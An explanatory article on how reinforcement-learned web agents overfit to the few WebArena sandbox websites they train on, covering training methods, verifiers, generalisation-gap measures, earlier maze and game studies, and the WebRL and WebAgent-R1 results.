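# Overfitting of reinforcement-learned web agents to a handful of sandbox websites

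## Sandbox websites and how agents are trained on them

A web agent is a language model, often one that also reads images, that carries out tasks in a browser. Given an instruction such as finding the best-rated ergonomic chair in a shop, it clicks, types and scrolls until it has found an answer or changed something on the site. Many researchers now train these agents by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and training makes the choices in its successful attempts more likely. Many groups train on the same handful of websites, which Zhou, Xu and colleagues released with *WebArena* (2023): an imitation shop, forum, code-hosting service, content-management system and map.

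A model overfits when it does well on its training material and worse on new material of the same kind. For a web agent, that model is the policy, which picks the next action based on the task, the page and the history. A policy trained on five sites may learn to read a page and find the right control, which would help on any site, or it may just learn those five sites. *WEBAGENT-R1* (Wei, Yao and colleagues, 2025) includes a run from the content-management system in which the agent looks for best-selling products by clicking element 7, the reports menu in the left sidebar, and then element 27, the bestsellers entry. Either a general skill at reading menus or a memory of where this menu sits would produce those two clicks.

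### What the agent sees and does

The environment consists of the site or sites, their data, the allowed actions and the check on success. At each step, it gives the model a representation of the current page. Zhou and colleagues provide three options: the page's HTML, which is the code a browser uses to build the page; a screenshot; or the accessibility tree, a shortened version of the page's structure that lists each relevant element with its role (link, button, text box), text and properties.

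The simplest tasks look like the worked example that Zhou and colleagues put in the prompt of their baseline WebArena agents. The agent has to find the price of an HP inkjet fax machine, and the browser is already on the WebArena shop's office-electronics page.

1. The model receives the page as a few numbered lines. Number 1744 is a link with the product's name, 1749 is a piece of text reading $279.49, and 1757 is a button that adds the product to the cart. Two more buttons follow. The model also receives the page's address, the instruction and a note that it has taken no action so far.
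2. The model matches the link to the product in the instruction and reads the price off the next line.
3. The model issues the action "stop" with $279.49 as its answer, and the attempt ends.

Answering the same question from the shop's home page would take longer. The agent would type the product's name into the search box (the action specifies the box's number, the text and whether to press Enter), then look for the product on the results page, which has its own numbers. If the instruction were to buy the machine, the agent would click 1757 and continue to the checkout. The sequence of pages and actions in one attempt is called a trajectory.

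WebArena's full action list covers clicking, hovering, typing, pressing keys, scrolling, opening and switching tabs, going back and forward, and going directly to a URL. Later work varies both what the agent sees and which actions it can take. Wei and colleagues give their agent simplified HTML and no screenshots. *Visual Agent Bench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) adds numbered marks to a screenshot so that the model can identify an element by its number. *WebGym* (Bai, Taymanov and colleagues, 2026) also uses screenshots, on the premise that the page as people see it supports more robust generalisation than its code.

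Liu and colleagues let the agent go to any address, while Wei and colleagues forbid use of the address bar in their prompt. This difference matters for overfitting because an agent that can enter addresses can open a page it remembers from training without finding the links that lead there.

### WebArena

Zhou and colleagues chose their sites by sorting the websites in about 200 examples from their own browser histories into categories. They built one site for each of the four most prominent categories, using open-source software and mostly data from real counterparts. The shop runs on Adobe's Magento and holds about 90,000 products. The forum runs on Postmill, an open-source counterpart of Reddit, and has 95 communities and 127,390 posts. The code-hosting site is a copy of GitLab with 300 repositories. The content-management system is Magento's administration portal, where a shop owner manages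 products and orders. The team also added an OpenStreetMap-based map of the north-eastern United States, an offline English Wikipedia, some user manuals, a calculator and a scratchpad.

Papers give different counts of WebArena's sites because of this mixture. Zhou and colleagues count four domains and class the map as a tool, but their list of the main sites they built has six entries because it includes the map and Wikipedia. *SkillWeaver* (2025) counts five, treating the map as an application domain and leaving out Wikipedia. Liu and colleagues also count five, and Wei and colleagues report their scores under the same five headings. An agent trained on all five sites has used only four code bases, because the shop and the content-management system are the customer-facing and administrative sides of one product.

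The benchmark has 812 tasks made from 241 templates, an average of 3.3 per template. A template is an instruction with blanks to fill in, such as one to create an account on one site identical to the user's account on another. Tasks from the same template have similar wording and plans but can differ in effort. For example, copying every repository that belongs to Facebook on GitLab takes many more steps than copying a single named repository. Some tasks involve finding information, while others involve reaching a certain page or changing content or settings. In 2023 the best GPT-4 agent completed 14.41% of the tasks, while computer science students completed 78.24% of a sample of them.

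Stored cookies automatically log the agent in as a user with an existing history. On the shopping site, this user has placed more than 35 orders over two years, and on the content-management system, the user is an owner with full rights. The agent therefore gets little practice at signing in, which is an obstacle on many real sites.

Each site comes as a Docker image, a package that contains the software and its data. To return a site to exactly the same starting state after an agent has used it, the researcher deletes the running copy and starts a new one from the image, which takes between a few seconds and a minute.

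Every task has a verifier, a program or model that decides whether an attempt succeeded. For questions, the verifier compares the agent's answer with a stored one. Some tasks require an exact match, and others require only that certain words appear. When an answer can be phrased in many ways, GPT-4 judges whether the meaning matches. For tasks that change a site, a short program checks the result. For example, if the task is to ask on the forum whether one needs a car in New York, the program fetches the newest post, checks that its URL belongs to the New York community, and looks for the requested words in its body. A few tasks are deliberately impossible, such as finding a phone number that the shop does not list, and the agent succeeds by reporting that the task cannot be done.

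These checks have faults. When Liu and colleagues selected 165 of the tasks for a cleaned subset called WebArena-Lite, they found wrong reference answers, overly strict matching and tasks that bugs in the environment made impossible. They corrected 30 or 39 of the 165 (their paper gives both figures). Such a fault unfairly lowers an agent's benchmark score, but it does more damage in training, because the verifier's result is the reward and a policy adapts to it just as readily when it is wrong.

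### Why researchers train on sandboxes

A sandbox website is a self-hosted site with fixed content that can be reset to the same starting state. The live web is larger and more varied but awkward to train on, because reinforcement learning compares repeated attempts at the same task, and on a live site the task may change between attempts. Bai and colleagues give the example of a shop's home page that displays different products at each visit, so the same clicks lead to different results. Changing content also makes stored answers out of date. When Bai and colleagues train on live sites, a language model writes a list of facts for each task, and an evaluator scores the attempt against that list.

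An untrained agent can also do harm on a real website. *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) points out that some actions, such as deleting an item, are irreversible. An agent that explores by trial and error will try them. Zhou and colleagues cite CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that sites use to keep programs out, as one reason to host their own sites. *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* (2026) kept only 220 of a set of 300 live-web test tasks because some of the sites block web agents. *WebAnything* (2026) still lists starting states, reproducibility and safe isolation as the difficulties of running agents on the real web.

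Chen and colleagues class WebArena as not ready for reinforcement learning because it lacks scalable resets and is expensive to run. This seems to contradict its designers' account, but the two are compatible because evaluation and training place different demands on resets. A reset of up to a minute matters little when evaluating 812 tasks, many of which change nothing on the site, but it matters much more in training that runs many attempts in parallel. Wei and colleagues give each parallel attempt its own browser and cookies, but this alone does not give each attempt its own copy of the site's database. They still trained on WebArena, as did *OpAgent* (2026), so the obstacles are cost and engineering.

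Agents can also be trained on live sites. Bai and colleagues and *OpenWebRL* (2026) both do this, though *OpenWebRL* describes the approach as largely underexplored for agents that work from screenshots. A group that trains on a few sandboxes has therefore accepted a narrower range of sites in exchange for more control.

### Imitation first, reinforcement second

Training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to copy recorded trajectories. Wei and colleagues call this stage behaviour cloning and minimise the loss

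$$L_{\text{BC}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(h_t,\,a_t)\sim D}\big[\log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)\big].$$

Here θ stands for the model's adjustable weights, D for the set of demonstrations, and 𝔼 for the average over the steps in D. The history h_t contains the pages and actions up to step t, a_t is the next action in the demonstration, and π_θ(a_t | h_t) is the probability the model assigns to that action. The loss falls as the model assigns more probability to the demonstrated actions.

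This stage matters because reinforcement learning needs some successes to start from. When Wei and colleagues skipped it and began with an ordinary 3-billion-parameter model that solved 6.1% of the test tasks, reinforcement learning made the model slightly worse. The model often produced malformed actions, so it rarely earned a reward.

The demonstrations are narrow. Liu and colleagues, who made the set that Wei and colleagues use, summarised the basic functions of each WebArena site, wrote about 40 task prototypes, and programmed a script to solve each one. They filled the prototypes with different products, prices and other details to produce 1,186 trajectories with 9,522 steps. (Wei and colleagues report 9,460 trajectories, but they almost certainly mean steps, since the number is so close to the step count.) A language model reworded the instructions for variety, but the solutions still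 came from the scripts. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the scripts handle only the prototypes they were written for and are unlikely to contain any trial and error. When reinforcement learning starts, the model has therefore already copied about 40 programmed procedures on the sites where it will practise. An experimenter who finds site-specific habits in the finished agent cannot attribute them to reinforcement learning without also testing the model as it was after imitation.

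In the second stage, online reinforcement learning, the model makes fresh attempts in the environment and learns from their rewards. The reward arrives only at the end of an attempt and is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Training seeks the weights that maximise

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{q\sim Q}\;\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid q)}\big[R(q,\tau)\big], \qquad R(q,\tau)\in\{0,1\}.$$

Q is the collection of training tasks, q is one task drawn from it, τ is a trajectory that the policy produces when it attempts q, and R(q,τ) is the verifier's score. Since R is either 0 or 1, J(θ) is the policy's expected success rate on the training tasks, and it doesn't measure performance on any other website.

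To raise J, the algorithm needs to know which attempts were better than usual. A common method, group relative policy optimisation, has the agent attempt the same task G times and compares the results with one another. The advantage of attempt i is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r)}{\operatorname{std}(r)}, \qquad r = (r_1,\dots,r_G),$$

where r_i is the reward of attempt i, r is the list of all G rewards, mean(r) is their average and std(r) is their standard deviation, a measure of how much they differ. Suppose the agent tries a task eight times and succeeds twice. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each success has an advantage of about 1.73 and each failure one of about −0.58. Training makes the actions in the two successes more likely and those in the six failures less likely. If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean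 and the task teaches nothing in that round.

Wei and colleagues apply the advantage to each token (a word or fragment of a word) of each action that the model wrote. Leaving out the averaging over tokens, actions and attempts, the quantity they maximise is

$$\min\big(\rho A_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}.$$

The ratio ρ is the token's probability under the current weights divided by its probability under the weights that generated the attempt. The clip function holds ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, with ε = 0.2, which removes the incentive to push a token's probability much further in one update. D_KL measures how far the policy has drifted from a reference policy, normally the one at the start of this stage, and its coefficient β = 0.001 keeps the penalty for drifting small.

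Every action in an attempt gets the same A_i, so an unnecessary action in a successful attempt gets as much credit as the click that completed the task.

### Three levels of overfitting

The narrowest kind of overfitting is to task instances, where the agent learns particular tasks but fails on new ones from the same sites. In an extreme case, an agent could report the price of a fax machine but not that of the printer listed beside it. Testing on new tasks from the same sites is enough to detect this.

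An agent has overfit to its training sites when it can do new tasks on them but not on other websites. Detecting this requires held-out sites, which supplied no training tasks or trajectories. Bai and colleagues built a test set of 1,167 tasks, each from a different website, and removed every training task from those websites. *Weasel* (Pesaran Zadeh, Choi and colleagues, 2026), which is about training on recorded trajectories rather than reinforcement learning, describes a sharp drop in performance on unseen websites and interaction patterns as normal for trained web agents.

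The broadest kind is overfitting to a family of environments. Sites within a family share conventions such as the page format, the action list, the style of the instructions and the way the verifier scores an answer. An agent may handle unfamiliar sites within its family but do poorly when these conventions change. The held-out websites of Bai and colleagues do not test for this, because the agent still works from the same kind of screenshots and is scored in the same way as in training. *OpAgent* changes more at once. Its agent trained on a local copy of WebArena and was then tested on 87 websites from outside the training distribution, with an automated judge. A low score in such a test could come from the sites, the conventions or the judge.

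### The generalisation gap

The usual measure of overfitting to sites is the generalisation gap,

$$\Delta(\theta) = S_{\text{train}}(\theta) - S_{\text{held}}(\theta),$$

where S_train(θ) is the success rate of the policy with weights θ on new tasks from the training sites and S_held(θ) its success rate on held-out sites. The tasks in the two groups should be of like difficulty. That condition is hard to meet, and without it a low score on a new site is no evidence of overfitting. The new site may have longer menus or stricter checks. The base model may also have been weak there from the start.

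Even models that nobody has trained on WebArena score differently across its sites. In the comparison by Wei and colleagues, OpenAI's o3 solved 46.7% of the GitLab tasks and 33.3% of the shop tasks. A test after training o3 on GitLab would therefore show a 13-point gap between the two sites even if the training had no effect. With 165 tasks spread over five sites, a difference of that size could also be chance. A single ranking of the sites by difficulty can't correct for these differences, because the ranking depends on the model. o4-mini did best on the forum (47.4%) and worst on the map (26.9%), while the model listed as GPT-4o-Turbo did best on the map (36.7%) and worst on the forum (10.5%).

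A fairer measure subtracts the gap that existed before training. With θ₀ for the weights at that point,

$$\Delta(\theta) - \Delta(\theta_0) = \big[S_{\text{train}}(\theta) - S_{\text{train}}(\theta_0)\big] - \big[S_{\text{held}}(\theta) - S_{\text{held}}(\theta_0)\big],$$

which is the gain on the training sites minus the gain elsewhere. Take a model that starts at 40% on the training sites and 25% on the held-out ones, and suppose training lifts the first figure to 60%. If the second rises to 45%, the gap is still 15 points and the whole improvement has carried over. If it stays at 25%, the agent has learned something that works only where it practised, though it has lost nothing. If it falls to 15%, training has damaged an ability that the model had before. Even this measure can mislead when one group of sites starts near its ceiling and leaves little room for gains, so the four success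 rates need to appear alongside it.

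## Why training on a few sites can reward memorised routes

A web agent's reward depends on where an attempt ends, not on how the agent got there. Wei and colleagues' agent, which clicked elements 7 and 27, would earn the same reward whether it had memorised those two clicks or read the menu. As long as the site stays the same, training favours one of these policies over the other only if it succeeds more often.

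### An illustrative calculation

Memorised routes may well succeed more often, because they are shorter. The numbers here are invented to show the mechanism. Suppose an agent can reach a report in three actions by recalling the route, or in seven by searching: it opens a menu, reads the entries, backs out, tries another menu and so on. Each action succeeds with probability 0.95, and one failure ruins the attempt. The two success rates are

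$$0.95^3 \approx 0.86 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.95^7 \approx 0.70.$$

The reward doesn't penalise long attempts, but every additional action is another chance to fail. If the policy recalls the route in half of its attempts and searches in the other half, it succeeds 78% of the time overall, and its rewards have a standard deviation of 0.42. Attempts that use recall succeed 86% of the time, so in a large group their average advantage is (0.86 − 0.78)/0.42, or about 0.19, while the average for attempts that search is about −0.19. Training therefore makes recall more common until the policy has almost stopped searching. Rewarding only one particular path would strengthen this effect.

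The result depends on both policies making mistakes at the same rate. But an agent that reads each page may notice a wrong click and go back. If that raised the reliability of each action to 0.98, the seven-step search would succeed 87% of the time and training would slightly favour it.

On a new site with a different layout, the memorised clicks lead to the wrong pages. Searching still works, and it works as often as before if the new site is equally easy to search.

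| Policy | Training site | New site | Generalisation gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always recalls | 86% | 0% | 86 points |
| Always searches | 70% | 70% | 0 points |
| Recalls if it knows the route, otherwise searches | 86% | 70% | 16 points |

A policy can memorise routes through its training sites and still search when it reaches an unfamiliar one. It performs better on the training sites than on a new site, but it does as well on the new site as a policy that always searches. However, once it knows every route through a fixed set of training sites, it never searches during training, so updates can damage its ability to search without lowering its training reward.

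Training on more sites makes recall less rewarding. Suppose a policy that always recalls has memorised the right route for a share c of its training tasks and fails the rest. It succeeds on 0.86c of them, which beats searching only if c is above 0.95⁴, or about 81%. If the policy gets enough practice to memorise 200 routes and each site needs 40, it can memorise five sites completely. With six sites, it has memorised 83% of the routes and succeeds on 71% of tasks, slightly better than searching. With seven, it has memorised 71% of the routes and succeeds on 61% of tasks, which is worse than searching. Nobody knows the real crossover point. Adding tasks on the same five sites also increases the number of routes, but those routes share menus and addresses, so they take less practice to memorise than routes on a new site.

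### What an agent can absorb from a fixed site

A whole route is only one of the things that a policy can pick up by practising on the same site.

- It can memorise addresses, so that a single action replaces a walk through several menus.
- It can learn the position of a menu or button, or its element number, without attending to the label.
- It can learn where a report lives, for example that bestsellers are under reports and not under products.
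- It can learn which search box works, if one box searches the whole site and another only filters the table on the screen.
- It can learn the answer format that the verifier accepts, such as a price with or without the currency sign.
- It can learn when to stop, including which kinds of request usually turn out to be impossible.

These habits fail under different conditions. A memorised address is useless on almost any other site, but the bestsellers report should be in the same place in other shops that run the same version of Magento. The answer format still works on a new site if the same verifier scores the answers. The original site can also change. *Build the web for agents, not agents for the web* (Lù, Kamath and colleagues, 2025) describes a site whose developers rewrite its code in a newer framework, which changes what the agent receives but not the interface, and another that gets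 a new visual design on the old architecture. The rewrite would mainly disrupt an agent that works from page code, and the redesign one that works from screenshots.

*Weblica* (2026) trains agents partly on cached copies of real websites, which are static, like self-hosted sandboxes. The paper lists among its limitations that these copies do not reflect later updates to the sites.

Knowing a site well helps an agent that will keep working there. In *WebChallenger*, Hwang, Zhang and Padwal (2026) list memory of a site's structure and fluency with common interaction patterns among the strengths that people have and web agents lack. They build both into the software around the model, and their system solves 56.3% of WebArena tasks without fine-tuning. When an agent moves to another site, memory stored outside the weights is easier to replace than a habit learned through reinforcement learning,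 which stays in the weights.

### The problem in general form

*Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme et al., 2021) illustrates the problem with a robot zookeeper that must find the otters in a new zoo. The robot can look through the windows of every habitat, which succeeds 95% of the time in any zoo, or follow a hand-drawn map that marks the otter enclosure unambiguously. Given only a few training zoos, it can learn to read all of their maps perfectly, so standard reinforcement learning teaches it to follow the map. But it may misread the map of a new zoo, and if it does so more than 5% of the time, looking through the windows would have been the better strategy.

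This robot uses what it observes, but it fails because it learned to interpret maps from too few examples. A web agent that reads every page could overfit in the same way, for instance by learning what a search icon looks like from only five sites.

The general argument is that many possible environments are consistent with what the agent saw in training, and at test time it faces one of them without knowing which. If D is the training evidence and M a possible environment, the quantity that matters for a policy π is

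$$\mathbb{E}_{M\sim P(M)}\big[J_M(\pi)\mid D\big],$$

where J_M(π) is the policy's expected reward in M, averaged over the environments that remain plausible given D. Standard methods instead find the best policy for a single environment, such as the one made up of the training sites. Ghosh and colleagues prove that such a policy can do arbitrarily badly by comparison with the policy that maximises the average. They also show that the latter may take actions that are not optimal in any of the plausible environments, because those actions hedge against uncertainty. Opening a menu just to see what it contains may be an action of this kind. It wastes a step on every site the agent knows, but it is sensible on a site it has never seen.

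However, the agent can ignore its uncertainty about the environment if one policy is optimal in every plausible one. Reading labels might come close to being such a policy if it took no extra steps and caused no extra mistakes, so it matters a lot how reliable reading is compared with recall.

Ghosh and colleagues tested the idea on a task in which an agent guesses the label of a picture and loses a point for every wrong guess until it gets it right. The trained agent always gave the same label for the same picture, so when its first guess was wrong, it kept repeating it. A version that worked through the labels by elimination did equally well on the training pictures and better on new ones. Web agents can get stuck in a similar way by repeatedly clicking a button that does nothing. Bai and colleagues found that penalising repeated ineffective actions made their agent learn from fewer attempts.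 A web agent's input includes its own history, so it can in principle detect that a click has failed, but it gets little practice at this on sites where its first choice is nearly always right.

### Earlier results from mazes and video games

Researchers had measured this kind of overfitting in games well before anyone trained language models on WebArena. They trained small neural networks from random weights on games with multiple levels, each with its own layout.

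Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018), in *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 mazes in which the agent collects good objects and avoids bad ones. On the simplest mazes, agents built on convolutional networks (networks that apply the same filters across the whole image) earned the maximum possible reward of 2.1 in training, however many mazes they trained on. On unseen mazes, they averaged −0.1 after training on 10 mazes, 1.2 after 100, 2.0 after 1,000 and 2.1 after 10,000. Training reward was therefore no guide to which agents could handle a new maze.

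In another test the team randomly swapped good and bad objects in each training maze, so there was no general rule to learn. Agents trained on 100 such mazes earned 2.1 on them and −0.6 on new ones, so they must have memorised the training mazes. But agents that could memorise did not necessarily rely on it. Larger convolutional networks fitted the random mazes better than smaller ones, yet after training on 10,000 ordinary mazes they still earned 2.1 on unseen ones. Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues attribute this to a match between the network's built-in biases and the regularities of the task.

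An algorithm called Brute relies entirely on memorised routes. It searches for a good fixed sequence of actions without using what is on the screen. According to figures the same paper cites, Brute beat the best learning method on 45 of 55 Atari games. Evaluators can expose this memorisation by adding randomness, such as occasionally repeating the agent's previous action. The same randomness did not expose overfitted neural networks, which kept high scores on their training mazes even with random starting positions. Similarly, a web agent may cope with a slow page or an unusual starting page on a familiar site but still fail on a new site.

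In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) measured how many training levels an agent needs to generalise. They made CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent must avoid obstacles to reach a coin at the far end. A program generates each level, so they could produce as many as they wanted. The better of their two main network designs solved the following percentages of levels:

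| Training levels | Solved in training | Solved among unseen levels |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.4% | 66.6% |
| 500 | 99.2% | 80.3% |
| 1,000 | 97.7% | 84.8% |
| 4,000 | 97.7% | 95.9% |
| 16,000 | 98.0% | 97.8% |
| Unlimited | 98.1% | 98.3% |

The simpler design solved 87.6% of unseen levels after training on 16,000. In a maze game from the same study, the gap was still 12 points with 16,000 mazes and closed at about 128,000. Adding randomness to the actions improved results on unseen CoinRun levels more than any other single remedy the team tried. Random starts also helped a little in the 2018 maze study, though they left plenty of overfitting, so the two studies conflict less than they seem to.

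Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, extended the method to the 16 games of the Procgen collection. Agents needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between their performance on training levels and on unseen ones. In one experiment, the team trained agents on the same levels in the same order every time. In most games the agents became competent at the first several levels, but a test with the levels in random order showed that they had learned "almost nothing about the underlying level distribution". This is the Procgen experiment most like training on a site that always resets to the same state. Ghosh and colleagues later trained a standard agent on only 50 levels of the Procgen maze game, and its score on unseen levels fell during training until it was worse than that of the random policy it had started from.

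More variety solved the problem in most of these experiments. *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (2018) also found that agents generalised well in simulation once the training data were diverse enough, though they overfitted more when they worked from natural images.

### More tasks or more environments

Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2026) argue in the position paper *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* that writing more tasks for existing websites does not replace adding environments, even though one site has room for thousands of tasks. They define an environment as a set of executable rules that fixes which actions are available, how the world responds, what the agent observes and what feedback it gets. A task consists of a goal, constraints, a starting state and a success check within those rules. Trajectory scaling collects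 more attempts at the same tasks, task scaling adds goals under the same rules, and environment scaling adds new sets of rules.

By this definition, WebArena has a large set of tasks, 812 in all, but only a handful of environments. Two sites with different code still count as the same environment for the agent if no sequence of actions could reveal a difference between them. Generated websites don't always count as new environments either. The paper classes a generator called Infinite Web as task scaling because it checks only the interface elements and paths that particular tasks need. A count of training sites can therefore overstate how many different environments an agent has trained on.

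The argument rests on what each kind of training maximises. Let V(E) be the agent's average return over the tasks of environment E, and let E₀ be the environment it trains in. Adding tasks to E₀ raises V(E₀), while the goal for a general agent is the average of V(E) over all the environments it may meet. The paper measures the mismatch as

$$\Delta_{\text{shift}} = \mathbb{E}_{E\sim p(E)}\big[\,|V(E) - V(E_0)|\,\big].$$

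Δ_shift uses absolute differences, so gains and losses on new sites don't cancel. If an agent scores 80% in E₀, 60% on one new site and 100% on another, the average difference is zero but Δ_shift is 20 points. This makes Δ_shift a poor measure of overfitting, because a gain on a new site raises it as much as an equal loss.

The derivation shows that maximising one quantity does not in general maximise the other. How far they diverge must be measured, and practice on more tasks in E₀ might still raise scores elsewhere. Zhang, Kong and colleagues largely accept that task scaling may be enough for an agent that will always work in one domain. Even then, they suggest training on variants of the target environment with altered layouts and content, which would make memorised positions unreliable but keep the basic rules the same.

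### What a pretrained model changes

The maze and game agents had to learn everything from their training levels. A language model has already been pretrained on a great deal of text about websites, so it can usually recognise a shopping cart and guess where a link labelled "Reports" leads. Before any training on WebArena, such models solve some of its tasks, so they can already search to some extent. Reinforcement learning strengthens behaviour that the model sometimes produces. If most of its successful attempts involve reading labels and checking results, training will strengthen those habits, which should help on any site.

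Procgen's 10,000 levels do not imply that a web agent needs 10,000 sites, because a website holds many pages and tasks, while a CoinRun level is one short obstacle course. Larger networks generalised better in both CoinRun and Procgen, which is mildly encouraging for language models, since they are far larger. But a large model can also memorise five websites more easily.

In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) provide the best direct support for the optimistic view, though their tasks involve no websites. They trained an 11-billion-parameter model that reads text and images, using either supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, and then tested it under changed rules. One task was a card game in which the model combines four cards to make 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. The other was street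 navigation, in which the model learned to answer with compass directions and then had to use "left" and "right". The prompt stated the rule each time.

| Task under the unseen rule | Before | After reinforcement learning | After supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, as text | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Cards, as images | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Navigation, as text | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
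| Navigation, with images | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |

The navigation figures are the share of correct steps. Reinforcement learning with one set of allowed actions improved performance with the other, a change that resembles moving to an unfamiliar interface. Supervised fine-tuning nearly destroyed an ability the model already had. If web agents behave the same way, most of their site-specific habits come from the imitation stage. Chu and colleagues still needed supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning to stabilise the model's output format.

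The experiment does not settle what happens when an agent trains on a few fixed sites. Four cards from thirteen ranks can form 1,820 different hands, so memorising answers is hard in a way that memorising five sites may not be. The prompt also told the model what had changed, whereas a web agent has to discover a new layout by looking. The gains in the card game were also small. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT? (2026)* accepts that reinforcement learning tends to generalise better but proposes to close the gap by filtering the data for supervised fine-tuning. If filtering does close it, the choice of examples is at least part of the explanation. Pesaran Zadeh and colleagues raised a web agent's score on an unfamiliar benchmark by 4.8 points by selecting its recorded training trajectories more carefully, without reinforcement learning.

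### What each view predicts

Both views predict that scores will rise on new tasks from the training sites, so those scores cannot distinguish them. Their predictions differ for the following measurements.

| Measurement | If training mostly teaches routes and site habits | If training mostly strengthens general behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Training sites with moved menus or changed addresses | Most of the gain disappears | Most of the gain remains |
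| Behaviour when a familiar action fails | The agent repeats it or gives up | The agent looks for another way |
| Held-out websites of like difficulty | Little gain, or a loss | A gain close to that on the training sites |
| More tasks on the same sites | Gains stay on those sites | Gains appear on other sites too |
| More training sites, with equal practice overall | Held-out scores rise clearly | Held-out scores change little |
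| The model before and after reinforcement learning | The gap widens | The gap stays the same or narrows |

The last comparison has to start from the model after imitation learning. Bai and colleagues report that training on more varied domains improved results on unseen websites. *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* used 97 sites for supervised fine-tuning with the same aim.

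A model can also improve on held-out websites just by learning to write actions in the correct format. The untrained 3-billion-parameter model of Wei and colleagues often wrote malformed actions, and correcting these will improve a model's results on every site that accepts the same actions. The model would have learned something general, but it might be no better at finding its way around an unfamiliar page. An experimenter can separate better formatting from better navigation by counting malformed actions before and after training, or by starting from a model that already makes very few.

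## Scores on the sites used for training

Agents trained on WebArena are usually tested on WebArena too. Researchers train the agent on some tasks, then score it on 165 others from the same five sites. Reinforcement learning has roughly doubled some agents' scores on this test. General skills and habits specific to these sites could each produce such a gain.

### How the tasks are divided

The 165 test tasks make up WebArena-Lite, a cleaned subset of WebArena. Liu and colleagues left out tasks that span several websites. One of their corrections changed the expected driving time between Pittsburgh and Philadelphia from 5 hours 47 minutes to 8 hours 33 minutes. The real drive takes about five hours, but the agent has to report the time shown on the sandbox's map.

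Wei and colleagues use the remaining 647 tasks for reinforcement learning. Liu and colleagues corrected 30 or 39 of the test tasks but none of these 647. If the 647 have faults at the same rate, about 120 to 150 of them have unreliable rewards.

The demonstrations for the imitation stage come from a third set, the 1,186 tasks that Liu and colleagues generated from about 40 prototypes. In one sample that Wei and colleagues reproduce, the instruction is to create a forum called VirtualRealityVanguard with four specified tags in its sidebar. The scripted solution clicks the "Forums" link and the "Create forum" button, then fills in the form. A sample with a different name and tags would need the same two clicks.

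Many test tasks probably share a template with training tasks. Liu and colleagues describe the 165 test tasks as having different templates, which seems to mean one task from each. WebArena has 241 templates, so the other 76 would supply only training tasks. If the two sets shared no template, those 76 would have to contain all 647 training tasks, an average of 8.5 each, while the average across the benchmark is 3.3. One test task asks for the monthly count of successful orders in a given period, and any other task from that template that differs only in the period is in the training set. None of the papers that use this split reports how many test tasks have such a counterpart.

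### WebRL

In *WEBRL*, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained models on tasks that their system generated during training. They first fine-tuned Llama-3.1 models of 8 and 70 billion parameters and GLM-4-9B on the WebArena-Lite demonstrations, then ran reinforcement learning in phases of four steps each.

1. A language model writes new instructions based on ones that the agent failed earlier.
2. A critic estimates the agent's chance of success on each instruction and keeps those between 0.05 and 0.75. GPT-4o removes requests that the sites cannot satisfy.
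3. The agent attempts the tasks. Another trained model judges each attempt from the instruction, the list of actions and the final page.
4. The agent trains on these attempts and on selected successes from earlier phases.

The generated instructions come without verifiers, so the system needs a judge. The judge's verdicts matched WebArena's checks on 80.8% of attempts at the test tasks and human labels on 79.4% of 100 other attempts. About one training reward in five may therefore be wrong. The final scores come from WebArena's checks, so the agent cannot have earned them just by exploiting the judge's mistakes.

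Unlike group relative policy optimisation, WebRL gives each action its own advantage:

$$A_t = \tfrac12\big[r_t + V_{t+1} - V_t\big] + \tfrac12\big[r_T - V_t\big].$$

V_t is the critic's estimate of the chance of success before action t, r_t is the immediate reward (zero until the end) and r_T is the final reward. Suppose a click raises the estimated chance from 0.3 to 0.6. Its advantage is 0.5 if the attempt succeeds and 0 if it fails, so a good click in a failed attempt is not penalized. A pointless click that leaves the estimate at 0.3 still has a positive advantage, 0.35, in a successful attempt, so training reinforces some unnecessary actions here too.

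The policy then minimises

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(a\mid s,I)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s,I)} - A\right)^2\right],$$

where s is the page together with the actions so far, I is the instruction and π_ref is the policy from the previous phase. The loss for an action is zero when its new probability equals its old one multiplied by e^(A/β). With an advantage of 0.5 and β = 1, the target is 1.65 times the old probability. With β = 0.1 it is 148 times, so the constraint hardly restrains the update. Qi and colleagues found that the agent overfitted the current phase's data when they set β to 0.01.

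### WebAgent-R1

Wei and colleagues use a simpler method, WebAgent-R1, which has no generated tasks or trained judge. The agent first learns to imitate the same demonstrations as WebRL's models, then practises on the 647 WebArena tasks, with rewards from the built-in verifiers. To save memory, the agent sees only the current page in full. A short placeholder replaces each earlier page, but the agent keeps a record of all its actions.

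Its parallel attempts share a web server. *WEBSERV* (2025) criticises this setup because it may cause interference and unstable training. For example, one attempt could edit a forum post that another is about to read.

The table gives success rates on WebArena-Lite for the four runs with a clear score before and after reinforcement learning.

| Model and method | Untrained | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
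|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, WebRL | 4.8% | 20.6% | 42.4% |
| GLM-4-9B, WebRL | 6.1% | 22.4% | 43.0% |
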